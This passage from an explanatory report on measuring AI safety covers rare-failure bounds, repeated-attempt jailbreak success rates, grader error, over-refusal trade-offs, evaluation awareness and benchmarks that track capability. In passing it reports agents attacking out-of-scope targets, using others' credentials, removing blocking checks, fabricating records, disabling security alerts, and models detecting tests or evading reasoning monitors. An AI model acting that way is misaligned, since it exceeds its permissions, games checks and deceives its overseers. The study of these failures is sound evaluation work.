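GPT-4o and o1 are similar in the first column but very different in the second. With 39 requests, chance could move the 50% by about 16 points either way, which is not enough to explain the gap. The "dangerous" label is less certain because it depends on the accuracy limit. At a limit of 60%, GPT-4o falls in the worst cell of the grid, but at 80%, none of the four models counts as having a dangerous capability. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, call their limits arbitrary and purely illustrative.

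Bowen and colleagues argue that a cautious result on either capability or refusal still leaves the other useful for planning, even if one alone seems enough to show that a model is safe. If the model cannot help build a weapon, testing its refusals shows whether the safeguards would work for a more capable successor, and if it reliably refuses, testing what it knows shows how bad a theft of the weights would be. The two results are therefore most useful to someone deciding what to do next, and a buyer with a short contract may need only the post-mitigation one. The proposal is also mainly about misuse and gives little guidance on a model that attacks without being asked.

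A safety score reported "with safeguards" also needs to specify who is using the product. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several leading models earned Good or Very Good ratings on AILuminate in ordinary use, but every model tested did worse against jailbreaks.

### How often and how badly

A plain failure rate counts every failure equally. Suppose a faked test costs the company $200, a deletion $2,000 and a leak of customers' records $100,000. The coding agent's 22 harmful runs then cost $213,000, or $426 per run, and the two leaks account for $400 of the $426. A rival that fakes 40 tests in 500 runs and does nothing else wrong fails more often, at 8% against 4.4%, but costs only $16 per run. Two leaks are too few for a reliable estimate of the leak rate, so the $426 could easily be several times too high or too low. A report should give the counts for each harm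 as well as the weighted total.

Frequency also depends on how often people make a given kind of request. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024. They multiply the share of harmful requests that it did not refuse on a benchmark by how common such requests are in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Per million queries, their figures give:

| Type of request | Refused on the benchmark | Requests per million | Not refused per million |
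|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 500 | 11 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 1,400 | 69 |
| Violence or extremism | 84.8% | 7,900 | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 59,300 | 11,500 |

The refusal rates for violence and sexual content are only four points apart, yet the model would answer almost ten times as many sexual requests as violent ones. This calculation assumes that real requests are as harmful as the benchmark's, and many are probably milder. (A summary table in the paper swaps the results for these two categories, but the full results are correct.)

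Yu and colleagues also estimate what failures cost. In one test, 0.6% of jailbreak attempts seeking copyrighted material succeeded against GPT-4 Turbo. They assume that such attempts make up 1% of queries, that 0.2% of infringements lead to a lawsuit or payment, and that a platform with 1,000 daily users handles about 3.65 million queries a year. With a typical award of $31,591, the expected liability is about $14,000 a year. That award is an average on a logarithmic scale, which gives little weight to rare huge awards. If the awards follow a log-normal distribution, the ordinary average is about 13 times higher, and the liability is about $180,000. Yu and colleagues intend only an order-of-magnitude estimate, but the choice of average alone changes the result by more than a factor of ten.

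### Compared with what

The coding agent's 3% rate of faked tests is an improvement if the previous version's rate was 6%, but it is worse than the company's human contractors if they fake tests 1% of the time. For misuse, the natural comparison is with what people could do without the system. If 20 of 100 novices can complete a harmful task with a search engine and 24 can with a model, evaluators could report a success rate of 24% or an "uplift" of 4 percentage points. Uplift is the better measure of what the model adds, though it would shrink if rival models that gave the same help were already freely available.

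AILuminate's grades are mostly relative to two reference systems built on openly available models. Suppose those systems break the standard in 4% of responses and a new product does so in 2%. If MLCommons later switched to references that break it in 1% of responses, the product's violation rate would go from half that of the references to twice that of the new ones, even though its behaviour hadn't changed.

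A comparison with an earlier model can also hide the absolute number. Astra's 34 flags were about half of Sol's, but that is still one for every 1,600 tasks. A company that ran a million similar tasks would expect around 630 flags.

A score for total harm also depends on how many people use the product. Yu and colleagues tested how models respond to American teenagers in mental-health scenarios. In scenarios about suicide attempts, 12.5% of responses from each of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 fell below the paper's standard, but the estimated total harm was about 14 times greater for Sol. Yu and colleagues put ChatGPT's share of use at about 20 times Claude's (59% against 3%), which implies that Sol did somewhat less potential harm per conversation. A health ministry would want the total, because it shows where an improvement would help the most teenagers, while a parent choosing between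 the two products needs the figure per conversation.

### What 210 benchmarks left out

Few benchmarks make all these choices explicit. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, coding each by hand for the risks it covered, how it turned results into numbers, and how it connected those numbers to real-world harm. They classified the risks using the Rumsfeld matrix, a risk-management tool that sorts risks by whether people are aware of them and whether they understand them.

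- 170 benchmarks (81%) tested only known, well-understood failures, such as responses to a fixed list of jailbreaks. Just two looked for risks that nobody had foreseen.
- 166 (79%) relied mainly or entirely on a pass-or-fail rate.
- 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels.
- 143 (68%) used isolated exchanges of one prompt and one response.
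- 72 (34%) stated which risks they covered and which they did not.

The counts are only indicative, because they depend on judgement, but the pattern would hold even with a good many coding errors. It also explains how a measured behaviour can diverge from the risk that a benchmark is meant to measure. A benchmark's makers begin with a broad idea such as "violent wrongdoing", choose prompts to represent it, and reduce the responses to a refusal rate. A model's refusal rate might rise because it has learned to recognise the prompts or has become more capable, and real violence might not fall. Similarly, halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm to users.

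The paper's ten recommendations, which its authors also turn into a design checklist, are easy to apply to the coding agent:

| Recommendation | For the coding agent |
|---|---|
| State the known blind spots | "We did not test requests for malware" |
| Look beyond fixed prompts | Have people and programs vary the bugs to provoke new kinds of misconduct |
| Treat familiar machine-learning faults as safety problems | Check whether misconduct rises in unfamiliar programming languages |
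| Relate frequencies to real exposure | Estimate how often engineers will give it bugs that it cannot fix |
| Justify the severity scale | Base the cost of a leak on past incidents |
| Report uncertainty | Give intervals, and leave a margin for conditions that the test missed |
| Define each harm and say whose values decide | Explain what counts as a faked test, and who judged the doubtful cases |
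| Fix and record every version | Keep the exact model, prompts and scoring program |
| Base the tests on real use | Take bugs from the company's own queue |
| Revise with the people affected | Ask engineers and customers which harms the test overlooked |

### Whether safety means anything without a stated use

Some would object to scoring a model's safety at all, arguing that a model on its own is neither safe nor unsafe. The same knowledge of chemistry can help a tutor or a poisoner. An agent that deletes files at random does no harm in a disposable test environment but could ruin a company if it had access to the live database. On this view, safety belongs to a system in use, with particular users, permissions and safeguards, and a safety score for the model alone means no more than a safe speed for a car on an unspecified road. Safety engineers similarly argue that a system is safe to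 operate in a given scenario, and the argument no longer holds if the scenario changes.

AISI's result gives the objection some support. When Astra asked for permission to attack, it often got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A tester who agreed with that reading would count fewer of the runs as unsanctioned. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked outside targets. Those attacks are harder to excuse because the instructions clearly ruled them out.

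The objection defeats a universal safety score, but not one tied to a stated use. The engineers could publish this statement with the coding agent's figures:

| Choice | Statement |
|---|---|
| Use | Fixing bugs in the company's private projects, unsupervised, with no access to live databases |
| Harms, and to whom | Faked tests and deleted work (engineers); leaked records (customers) |
| Source of harm | The agent's own conduct; misuse by employees not tested |
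| Capability or propensity | Propensity, on bugs that it cannot fix |
| Version | The product as sold, with its standard filters |
| Weighting | Counts for each harm, then cost per run |
| Comparison | The previous version of the agent, and human contractors on the same bugs |

Anyone who gives the agent access to a live database is going beyond the stated use and needs a new test. Stating the use is harder for the developer of a general-purpose model, whose customers will use it in thousands of ways. The developer could publish scores for a few common uses, such as unsupervised coding and medical questions from the public, and customers could start from the score for the closest use. A hospital with an unusual use would still have to run its own tests.

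## How to measure safety

After stating the harms and conditions, the testers run the system many times, and a grader marks each run as harmful or not. The safety score is the share of harmful runs. The hypothetical coding agent faked a test result in 15 of 500 runs, so its score is 3%. This score can be misleading because some failures are too rare to appear in 500 runs, attackers try more than once, graders make mistakes, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

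### When the test finds no failures

Suppose the engineers run the agent 1,000 times on ordinary bugs and it never deletes a colleague's work. The true deletion rate could still be above zero, but the usual formula gives a standard error of zero. It is better to work out how high the true rate could be before 1,000 runs without a deletion would be surprising.

If the agent deletes work with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no deletions in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

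(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 1,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.3%. If people use the agent a million times a day, that rate would mean 3,000 deletions a day. The agent may never delete anything, but 1,000 clean runs can't rule out a number that large.

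Kaur also calculates how often a system with a given failure rate would pass a test without a single failure:

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model fails on none of them, that is strong evidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 100, but almost no evidence that it is below 1 in 10,000. The largest of the eight suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. Kaur concludes that safety benchmarks are adequate for common harms, but that for very rare ones developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

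These calculations assume independent runs, but benchmark makers often write many prompts from one template. If 1,000 prompts come from 40 templates, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, the test gives only about as much information as 290 independent prompts. As a rough guide, the upper bound then rises from 0.3% to 1%.

A failure rate also depends on whether prompts or responses are counted. Anthropic sampled five responses from Claude 2, a 2023 model, to each of 328 harmful prompts, and reported that on 4 of the prompts the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal. If each of those four prompts produced between one and five bad responses, the rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.2%. Kaur points out that the published figures are not enough to determine the exact rate. Users receive individual responses, so they would want the rate per response.

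When a test finds only a few failures, an exact binomial interval is more reliable than the usual formula. *PresenceBench* (2026), which tests how models adapt to a user's state of mind, reports 13 safety failures in 360 cases as 3.6%, with an exact interval of 1.9% to 6.1%. The interval for the coding agent's 15 faked tests in 500 runs is 1.7% to 4.9%, and the interval for its two leaks of customers' records is 0.05% to 1.4%. If each leak costs $100,000, the expected cost of leaks could be from about $50 to $1,400 per run.

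Small counts also make comparisons unreliable. In *PresenceBench*, models failed 6 of 72 cases under an experimental set-up and 1 of 72 under the ordinary one. The difference is not statistically significant, but its interval runs from −0.6 to +15.7 percentage points, so it would be wrong to claim that the experimental set-up is just as safe. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends an equivalence test for such claims. Testers decide in advance what difference would be too small to matter, say 2 points, and claim equal safety only if the data rule out anything larger. *PresenceBench* would need far more than 72 cases per group to pass such a test.

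### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A developer that expects a billion requests cannot run a billion tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, try to predict the failures from a small test instead. For each request in the test, they measure the chance of a harmful answer, which may be, for example, one in a million for a request that the model refuses nearly every time. They mostly do this using the probabilities that the model assigns to a particular harmful text, which takes much less compute than sampling millions of answers.

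Then they look at how the risk of the worst request grows with the number of requests. They find a regular pattern. If the chance for the worst request is written as a power of ten, the exponent shrinks by about the same proportion each time the number of requests grows tenfold. In this invented example it shrinks by a third:

| Number of requests | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
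| Exponent | −6 | −4 | −2.67 | −1.78 |
| Chance that the worst request succeeds | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 | 1 in 60 |

The testers measure the values in the first two columns and extrapolate the rest. From the extrapolation, a developer who saw no harmful answers in 1,000 requests would learn that 100,000 requests probably include one that produces a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts.

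Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. That is a wide margin, but a clean test result alone gives no estimate of the risk. Their forecasts for the worst request were too low about a third of the time, and these errors are dangerous because they falsely reassure developers. The method relies on the ten riskiest requests in the test, so a different sample can change the forecast considerably. It also assumes that real requests resemble the tested ones, which is not true if attackers adapt.

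*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) estimates how often a rare failure occurs by studying settings that make it more common. For 30 of 35 targets, each with at least five observed failures to check against, the estimate was within a factor of three of the measured rate. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) predicts the minimum number of answers a model will probably give to each prompt before an unsafe one appears. A developer could put stricter checks on prompts where that number is low.

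### One attempt or a hundred

The attack success rate is the share of deliberate attempts to obtain harmful behaviour that succeed. In practice researchers often count a request as a success if any of several attempts at it worked, and this changes the number enormously. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 1%:

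| Attempts | 1 | 10 | 100 | 392 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one success | 1% | 10% | 63% | 98% |

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published claim that one attack on a Llama 2 model was far better than another, with a success rate of 89% against 31%. The 31% came from judging a single answer to each request. The 89% came from generating 392 answers to each request and judging the one that a scoring model ranked as most harmful. The two figures measure different things, so comparing them doesn't tell us which attack is better.

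Repeating a plain request can draw a harmful answer from a model without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to another Llama 2 model 50 times each, and for 83% of the requests at least one answer counted as harmful. In an earlier study of that model, the best of 17 attack methods reached 88% with about the same number of attempts, though the two studies used different graders, so the comparison is loose. A researcher who claims that an attack is clever should therefore first show that it beats asking repeatedly.

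The attack success rate for one attempt isn't enough to calculate the rate for 100. If the average is 1%, every request may have a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt, in which case about 63% of requests will succeed at least once in 100 attempts. Alternatively, one request in 100 may always succeed and the others never, in which case the rate stays at 1% however many attempts the attacker makes. The report should therefore give measured rates at several numbers of attempts, such as 1, 10 and 100, with the same limits for every system.

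Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate the same quantity, which rules out comparing one attempt with the best of 392, and they must measure it accurately. Rates based on the 160 requests can be inaccurate because many of the requests were not harmful. One was a question about how the subscription model of adult websites works. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten requests in the political activities category would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered. Helpful answers to the other nine still worsen a model's safety score.

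Even a valid rate may be weak evidence about the system under test. Kaur asks how often a team of attackers would succeed against a system known to be unsafe and against one known to be acceptable. If the rates are 90% and 10%, one failed campaign cuts the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. If they are 90% and 85%, it cuts those odds by a factor of only 1.5. Testers can estimate the 90% by trying their attacks on a model they know to be unsafe, but few developers publish the result. An expert who sends 100 prompts, adapting each to the last answer, has statistically made one attempt, because the prompts are not independent.

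### Harmless requests that the system refuses

A system that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful requests. To expose this, testers need a second set of harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, such as a request to repair a security hole alongside a request to exploit it. Suppose the engineers try 100 of each on three versions of the coding agent. The last two columns apply the results to 100,000 real requests, of which 100 are harmful:

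| Version | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | 99,900 |
| Strict | 98% | 30% | 2 | 29,970 |
| Relaxed | 96% | 5% | 4 | 4,995 |

The relaxed version answers two more harmful requests than the strict one but makes about 25,000 fewer needless refusals. That is a good trade if the harmful requests are for spam scripts, but probably a terrible one if they are for help with a weapon. Neither refusal rate is enough to choose between the versions, so the report should give both, along with an estimate of how common harmful requests are.

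Models can differ widely in how they trade wrong refusals against missed ones. *RefusalBench* (2025) tests whether models decline questions that the supplied documents can't answer, rather than harmful questions. GPT-4o wrongly refused 62.8% of the questions it should have answered and failed to refuse 4.3% of those it should have refused. For o4-mini the figures were 17.8% and 21.5%. A table of correct refusals alone would have put GPT-4o far ahead and omitted its much higher rate of wrong refusals.

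An unrelated benchmark with the same name, *RefusalBench* (2026), tests 19 models on questions from biological research. The models first received 15 prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused at most 1.3% of the time. Because these models answer almost any request, their answers to legitimate biologists are not evidence that they can distinguish legitimate requests from harmful ones.

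Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports how the model handled both benign and harmful requests. In conversation, the model rarely refused benign requests, but its rate of harmless responses to single harmful requests was slightly lower than that of Claude Opus 5. As an agent without its production safeguards, it helped with benign and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. If the card had reported only the benign and dual-use results, the model would seem to be a pure improvement.

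For agents, the pairing can cover actions as well as requests. *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026) has 300 matched pairs of tasks, in which an action is safe in one version and unsafe in the other. On its stricter measures, an agent gets credit only if it behaves correctly in both versions, so an agent that never acts scores zero.

### Graders and the runs they cannot mark

Few teams can afford to have people read every run, so most use a language model as the grader. It makes two kinds of mistake: missing harmful outputs and flagging harmless ones. If it catches a share s of the harmful outputs and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, the measured rate is:

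measured rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the grader is right about 80% of the outputs from each. The systems still get different scores. These error rates follow from their figures:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs caught (s) | 76% | 90% |
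| Harmless outputs wrongly flagged (f) | 16% | 30% |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

A reader would conclude that A is safer, when the two systems differ only in how the grader scores their answers. In one study, two graders often mistook Claude 2.1's particular way of answering safely for harm, but rarely made that mistake with other models. If testers know s and f for each system, they can calculate the true rate as (measured rate − f) / (s − f), which gives 50% for both A and B.

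False alarms distort the measured failure rate most when real failures are rare. Suppose the coding agent fakes tests in 1% of runs, and the grader catches 90% of these but also flags 2% of honest runs. The measured rate is 2.9%, and about two-thirds of the flagged runs are honest. The engineers can correct this with little effort by reading every flagged run. They should also read some unflagged runs to check for missed failures. If the grader flagged 15 runs of 500, and the engineers read 100 of the remaining 485 and find no failures, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3% on the share of unflagged runs with faked tests, or about 14 runs.

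Testers should also compare the grader's labels with human labels and publish the agreement. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) used a model to classify the reasons other models gave for their decisions, and compared its labels with those of two human annotators. Agreement was 92% to 94% for decisions about whether to look at safety evidence. For decisions about what to do with the evidence, the grader agreed with one annotator as well as the annotators agreed with each other, but less well with the other annotator, so Tafveez treats those results as approximate.

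High agreement on ordinary outputs doesn't guarantee accuracy on deceptive ones. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Panfilov and colleagues in which models' dishonest answers fooled every jailbreak detector that looked only at outputs.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) lets a grader decline to judge when it is unsure, and puts an upper bound on its error rate for the cases it does decide. This makes the decided cases more trustworthy but leaves a pile of undecided ones. Crashed runs, empty answers and broken logs belong in the same pile. If 25 of the coding agent's 500 runs are unusable and it faked a test in 15 of the others, the treatment of those 25 matters more than the sampling error:

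| Treatment of the 25 unusable runs | Rate of faked tests |
|---|---|
| Count all as safe | 15 of 500, or 3.0% |
| Leave out | 15 of 475, or 3.2% |
| Count all as unsafe | 40 of 500, or 8.0% |

A rival with 20 faked tests and no unusable runs scores 4.0%, so it may be better or worse than the company's agent. The report should list unusable runs separately, as *EpiSEM-Bench* does with invalid and unfinished ones, and give the lowest and highest possible scores. It also helps to find out why the runs broke, since a network fault isn't misconduct, but an agent that crashed because it had deleted its own working files did something unsafe.

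### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises it is being tested, which may change what it does. Researchers usually measure it by counting how often the model mentions a test in its written reasoning. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that this rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run.

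More recent models show more evaluation awareness. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's system card as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra, which by thezvi's account was already highly aware and did not always reveal it. The card also reports that the new model is better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If so, counting how often a model's reasoning mentions being tested will increasingly understate how often the model recognises a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that stronger models are better at spotting inconsistent tool responses and artificial data, so a test that seemed realistic to earlier models may look fake to newer ones.

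A good score is weaker evidence of safety if the model recognises the test, because a dangerous model might have got the same score. The 1,000 clean runs discussed earlier gave an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. If the model recognised 80% of them as tests and would have behaved well in those regardless of how it behaves in use, only the other 200 runs are informative, and the upper bound rises to 3/200, or 1.5%. At a million uses a day, that allows up to 15,000 daily failures instead of 3,000. If the model recognised every test, the clean result would place no limit on its failure rate in use, and running more tests of the same kind wouldn't help.

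Models can also look less safe in tests than they are in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in an OpenAI test of whether agents respect warnings with how they behaved in comparable real situations. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, and that they mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, against 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

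The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of this. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, perhaps because they took the warning itself for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then found that telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the right purpose substantially raised its success rate and naming the wrong one substantially lowered it. This experiment is better evidence than the correlation, since harder cases could have caused both the wrong guesses and the failures.

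The finding favours OpenAI, which was studying its own models. It also covers only one kind of behaviour, and the test cases only approximately matched the real ones. Readers should not infer that a model with a bad score is probably safe in use. Still, testers should record whether a model detected a test and what purpose it attributed to it. A report could also give separate scores for runs with and without signs of test awareness.

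### Checking the test against real use

According to OpenAI, models that scored better in the warnings test also tended to do better in actual use. A test can therefore rank models usefully even when its failure rates are wrong. Finding the actual failure rate also requires data from use.

One reason for the difference is that test prompts seldom resemble what people type. Kaur compared two sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries, using two measures of text similarity. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The mismatch is partly intentional, because most users are not attackers, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare with. But testers can't use a clean result on one kind of request to put a limit on failures with another kind unless they can justify a link between the two.

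OpenAI combines fixed tests with observation during training and use, and with AI agents that search for misconduct. Infobae reports that these auditing agents caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records. In a separate case inside the company, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, and the agent switched off security alerts because it thought the instruction covered them too. A test designer would have been unlikely to anticipate this failure. Searching hard for failures finds examples, but the share of searches that succeed does not measure how often users would encounter the problem.

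To estimate a rate, the company needs a random sample of real work. Suppose its engineers review 400 real runs in which the coding agent could not fix the bug, and find that it faked a test in 24, or 6%. The evaluation had given 3%. The difference is 3 points, with a 95% interval of 0.2 to 5.8, so the evaluation probably understated the problem, though by how much is still very uncertain. The engineers should publish both figures and look for what the bugs used in the evaluation lacked, such as a deadline in the instructions. If they can review only 50 real runs and find no faked tests, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 6%, which is too loose to confirm or contradict the 3%.

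## Checking that a safety score measures safety

Testers can sample carefully, grade accurately and still publish a safety score that mostly reflects how capable a model is, or how readily it refuses. Construct validity is how well a test measures what its makers claim it measures. It also depends on what the test is used for. For example, a test of whether a model can spot danger in another agent's log may work well for choosing a monitor but poorly for choosing an agent.

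Before publishing a safety score, testers can check whether it correlates with capability, work out what a policy that ignores its input would score, and see whether other tests give similar results. The second check takes minutes, while the other two need results from many models.

### Correlation with capability

If the safest models on a benchmark are simply the most capable ones, a developer can raise its safety score by training a bigger model. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used that word for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. Their method for finding the benchmarks that make this easy has four steps:

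1. Collect many models' scores on general capability tests. Ren and colleagues used 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and reading, and 26 chat models.
2. Rescale each test so that its scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Otherwise the tests with the most spread-out scores would dominate.
3. Find the weighted sum of test scores known as the first principal component, as Epoch did for its benchmarks. Each model's weighted sum is its capability score. These ran from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen 1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, and explained 70.8% of the variation.
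4. Arrange the safety benchmark so that higher means safer, and calculate the Spearman correlation between the models' capability scores and their safety scores.

Spearman's correlation compares rankings. With n models, no ties, and d as the difference between a model's two ranks, it is:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared rank differences sum to 4 and Spearman's ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The coefficient ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

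Benchmarks that researchers had used as measures of safety turned out to lie almost anywhere on this scale:

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising stronger models) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
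| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| GCG attacks | Resisting computer-generated jailbreaks | −0.28 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with capability at 0.8 is hardly distinct from them. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 0.4 as low. The negative correlations mean that more capable models did worse, because they flattered users more and contained more knowledge that would help an attacker.

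A benchmark's subject was a poor predictor of how its scores correlated with capability. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes some questions with enough context to answer and others that are deliberately ambiguous. Scores on the answerable questions have a correlation of 0.77 with capability, while scores on the ambiguous ones have a correlation of −0.37. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for presenting results on the answerable questions as a safety measure, although BBQ's creators had included those questions only for contrast.

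The scoring rule can also create a correlation between a safety score and accuracy. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. But on the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, the first gets 0.09 and the second gets 0.24, where lower is better. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and the Brier score, but only 0.20 between accuracy and a measure that isolates calibration.

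They also warn that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. A benchmark that assigned scores at random would have a correlation near zero.

One reasonable objection to the method is that some kinds of safety should improve with capability. A model that understands medicine is less likely to recommend a fatal dose, so a test of medical advice would be suspicious if scores didn't rise with capability. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems cause fewer accidents. They conclude that if a benchmark does capture a safety property and correlates highly with capability, the problem will probably shrink as models improve, so safety researchers should work on something else.

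That advice is about research effort, and the benchmark is still usable. Suppose a new version of the coding agent fakes tests in 3% of runs instead of 6%. If other agents of equal capability also average 3%, the customer still gets a safer agent, but the vendor can't credit its safety training for the improvement. If the others average 6%, the vendor has some evidence that the training helped. A high correlation with capability therefore casts more doubt on claims about why a safety score improved than on the score itself.

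The correlation also depends on which models are compared. The 26 models that Ren and colleagues compared ranged from half a billion to 180 billion parameters, and models that far apart in size will score differently on almost any test that requires reading. If a buyer is choosing between three leading models, their safety scores could differ for other reasons.

These figures are now history, since they describe models such as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. Later studies have found weaker or less stable links. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether agents reach for dangerous tools, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote on models' answers. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, an audit from July, measured capability with two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA, and then enlarged their set of models:

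| Safety measure | First 21 models | Enlarged set of 40 or 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 | −0.16 |
| Safety under jailbreak prompts | +0.08 | +0.34 |

Neither change is statistically clear, but models of similar capability behaved very differently. On the blackmail and leaking measure, where 1 is safest, o3-mini scored 0.99, Grok 4.3 scored 0.70 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.19. If the scores depended only on capability, all three would be roughly the same.

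So testers can't rely on a correlation from 2024, or on one calculated from only a few models. On one measure in the audit, the correlation with MMLU fell from 0.85 across the first nine models to 0.16 across 20.

### Mindless policies

A safety benchmark should give a poor score to a program that does not assess safety. R-Judge, one of the four agent-safety benchmarks in the audit, fails this check on its headline metric. The model being tested reads logs of agents' actions and labels each log safe or unsafe. Of the 571 logs, 301 are unsafe, a share π of 0.527.

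R-Judge's headline metric is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe logs that the model catches). A program that answers "unsafe" every time catches every unsafe log, so its recall is 1. Its precision is π, because that is the share of all logs that are unsafe. Then:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 = 2π / (1 + π) = 1.054 / 1.527 = 0.690

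Of the 21 models with valid results, five had F1 scores between 0.30 and 0.57, below the score of a program that labels every log unsafe without reading it. Yet all five could tell safe logs from unsafe ones to some degree. Wang and colleagues note that statisticians already knew of this weakness in F1. The problem gets worse as unsafe cases become more common. If 90% of the logs were unsafe, the same program would score 0.95.

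Other metrics show what F1 misses. Specificity is the share of safe logs that the model correctly calls safe, and balanced accuracy is the average of specificity and recall. In this table, the figures for the always-safe program, the coin toss and Llama's F1 are calculations from the audit's data:

| Policy or model | F1 | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unsafe" | 0.69 | 0 | 0.50 |
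| Always "safe" | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Coin toss | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | About 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| o3-mini | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.76 |

Llama-3.1-8B labels nearly everything unsafe, while o3-mini almost never flags a safe log but misses close to half of the unsafe ones. They look equal on F1. Specificity alone would be no better, because a program that always answers "safe" gets a perfect score. Only balanced accuracy gives all three policies that ignore the log's content a score of 0.50 and places o3-mini clearly above them.

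The policies worth trying depend on the test, and include refusing every request, answering every question with the same letter and, for the coding agent, never opening a file. If the results table shows that an idle agent fakes no tests, readers will know to check how many bugs each agent fixed.

### Agreement with other tests

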